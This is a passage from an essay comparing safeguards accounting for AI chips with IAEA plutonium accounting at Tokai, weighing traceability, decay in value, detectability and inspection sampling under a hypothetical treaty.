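Inspectors can count chips exactly, and chips don't stick to the inside of a building as plutonium powder does. If a chip balance is 37 short, inspectors should also be able to find the 37 missing serial numbers in the records, along with the last company that recorded each one. At Tokai, a gap of 8 kilograms could have been theft, powder stuck in the plant, or detector error, and no record could show which. Small discrepancies are therefore worth investigating for chips, though inspectors of a powder plant have to accept them as normal.

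Chips also lose their importance faster. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's worth missing in 1990 would still be a bomb's worth today. Newer chips soon outperform older ones, and Tom's Hardware noted that changes in American policy might already allow some of the smuggled servers to be exported under licence. An inspectorate could reasonably spend less effort on a ten-year-old gap in a chip balance than on one from last month, but the IAEA cannot do this with plutonium.

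In other respects chips are harder to control. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through steel, so a detector at an exit can pick it up inside a closed container. An unplugged chip gives off nothing comparable. Plutonium is also toxic and needs sealed containers, whereas servers travel by ordinary freight and look like other electronics when packed in unmarked boxes. A thief can relabel a chip, but would need an industrial plant to change the isotopic mix of plutonium.

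The stuck plutonium was in 17 known boxes in one building, and one operator controlled them. The invented country's uninstalled chips could be spread among dozens of carriers, depots and vendors, some of them abroad. Inspectors might need permission from several governments to check a random sample, and a single refusal would leave unchecked a place that could hold missing chips.

Chips also have no accepted equivalent of the 8 kilograms that count as a significant quantity of plutonium. The limit of 10,000 chips used here is an illustration. A treaty that set the limit at 100 chips would need about 3,000 checks instead of 30 for the same confidence.
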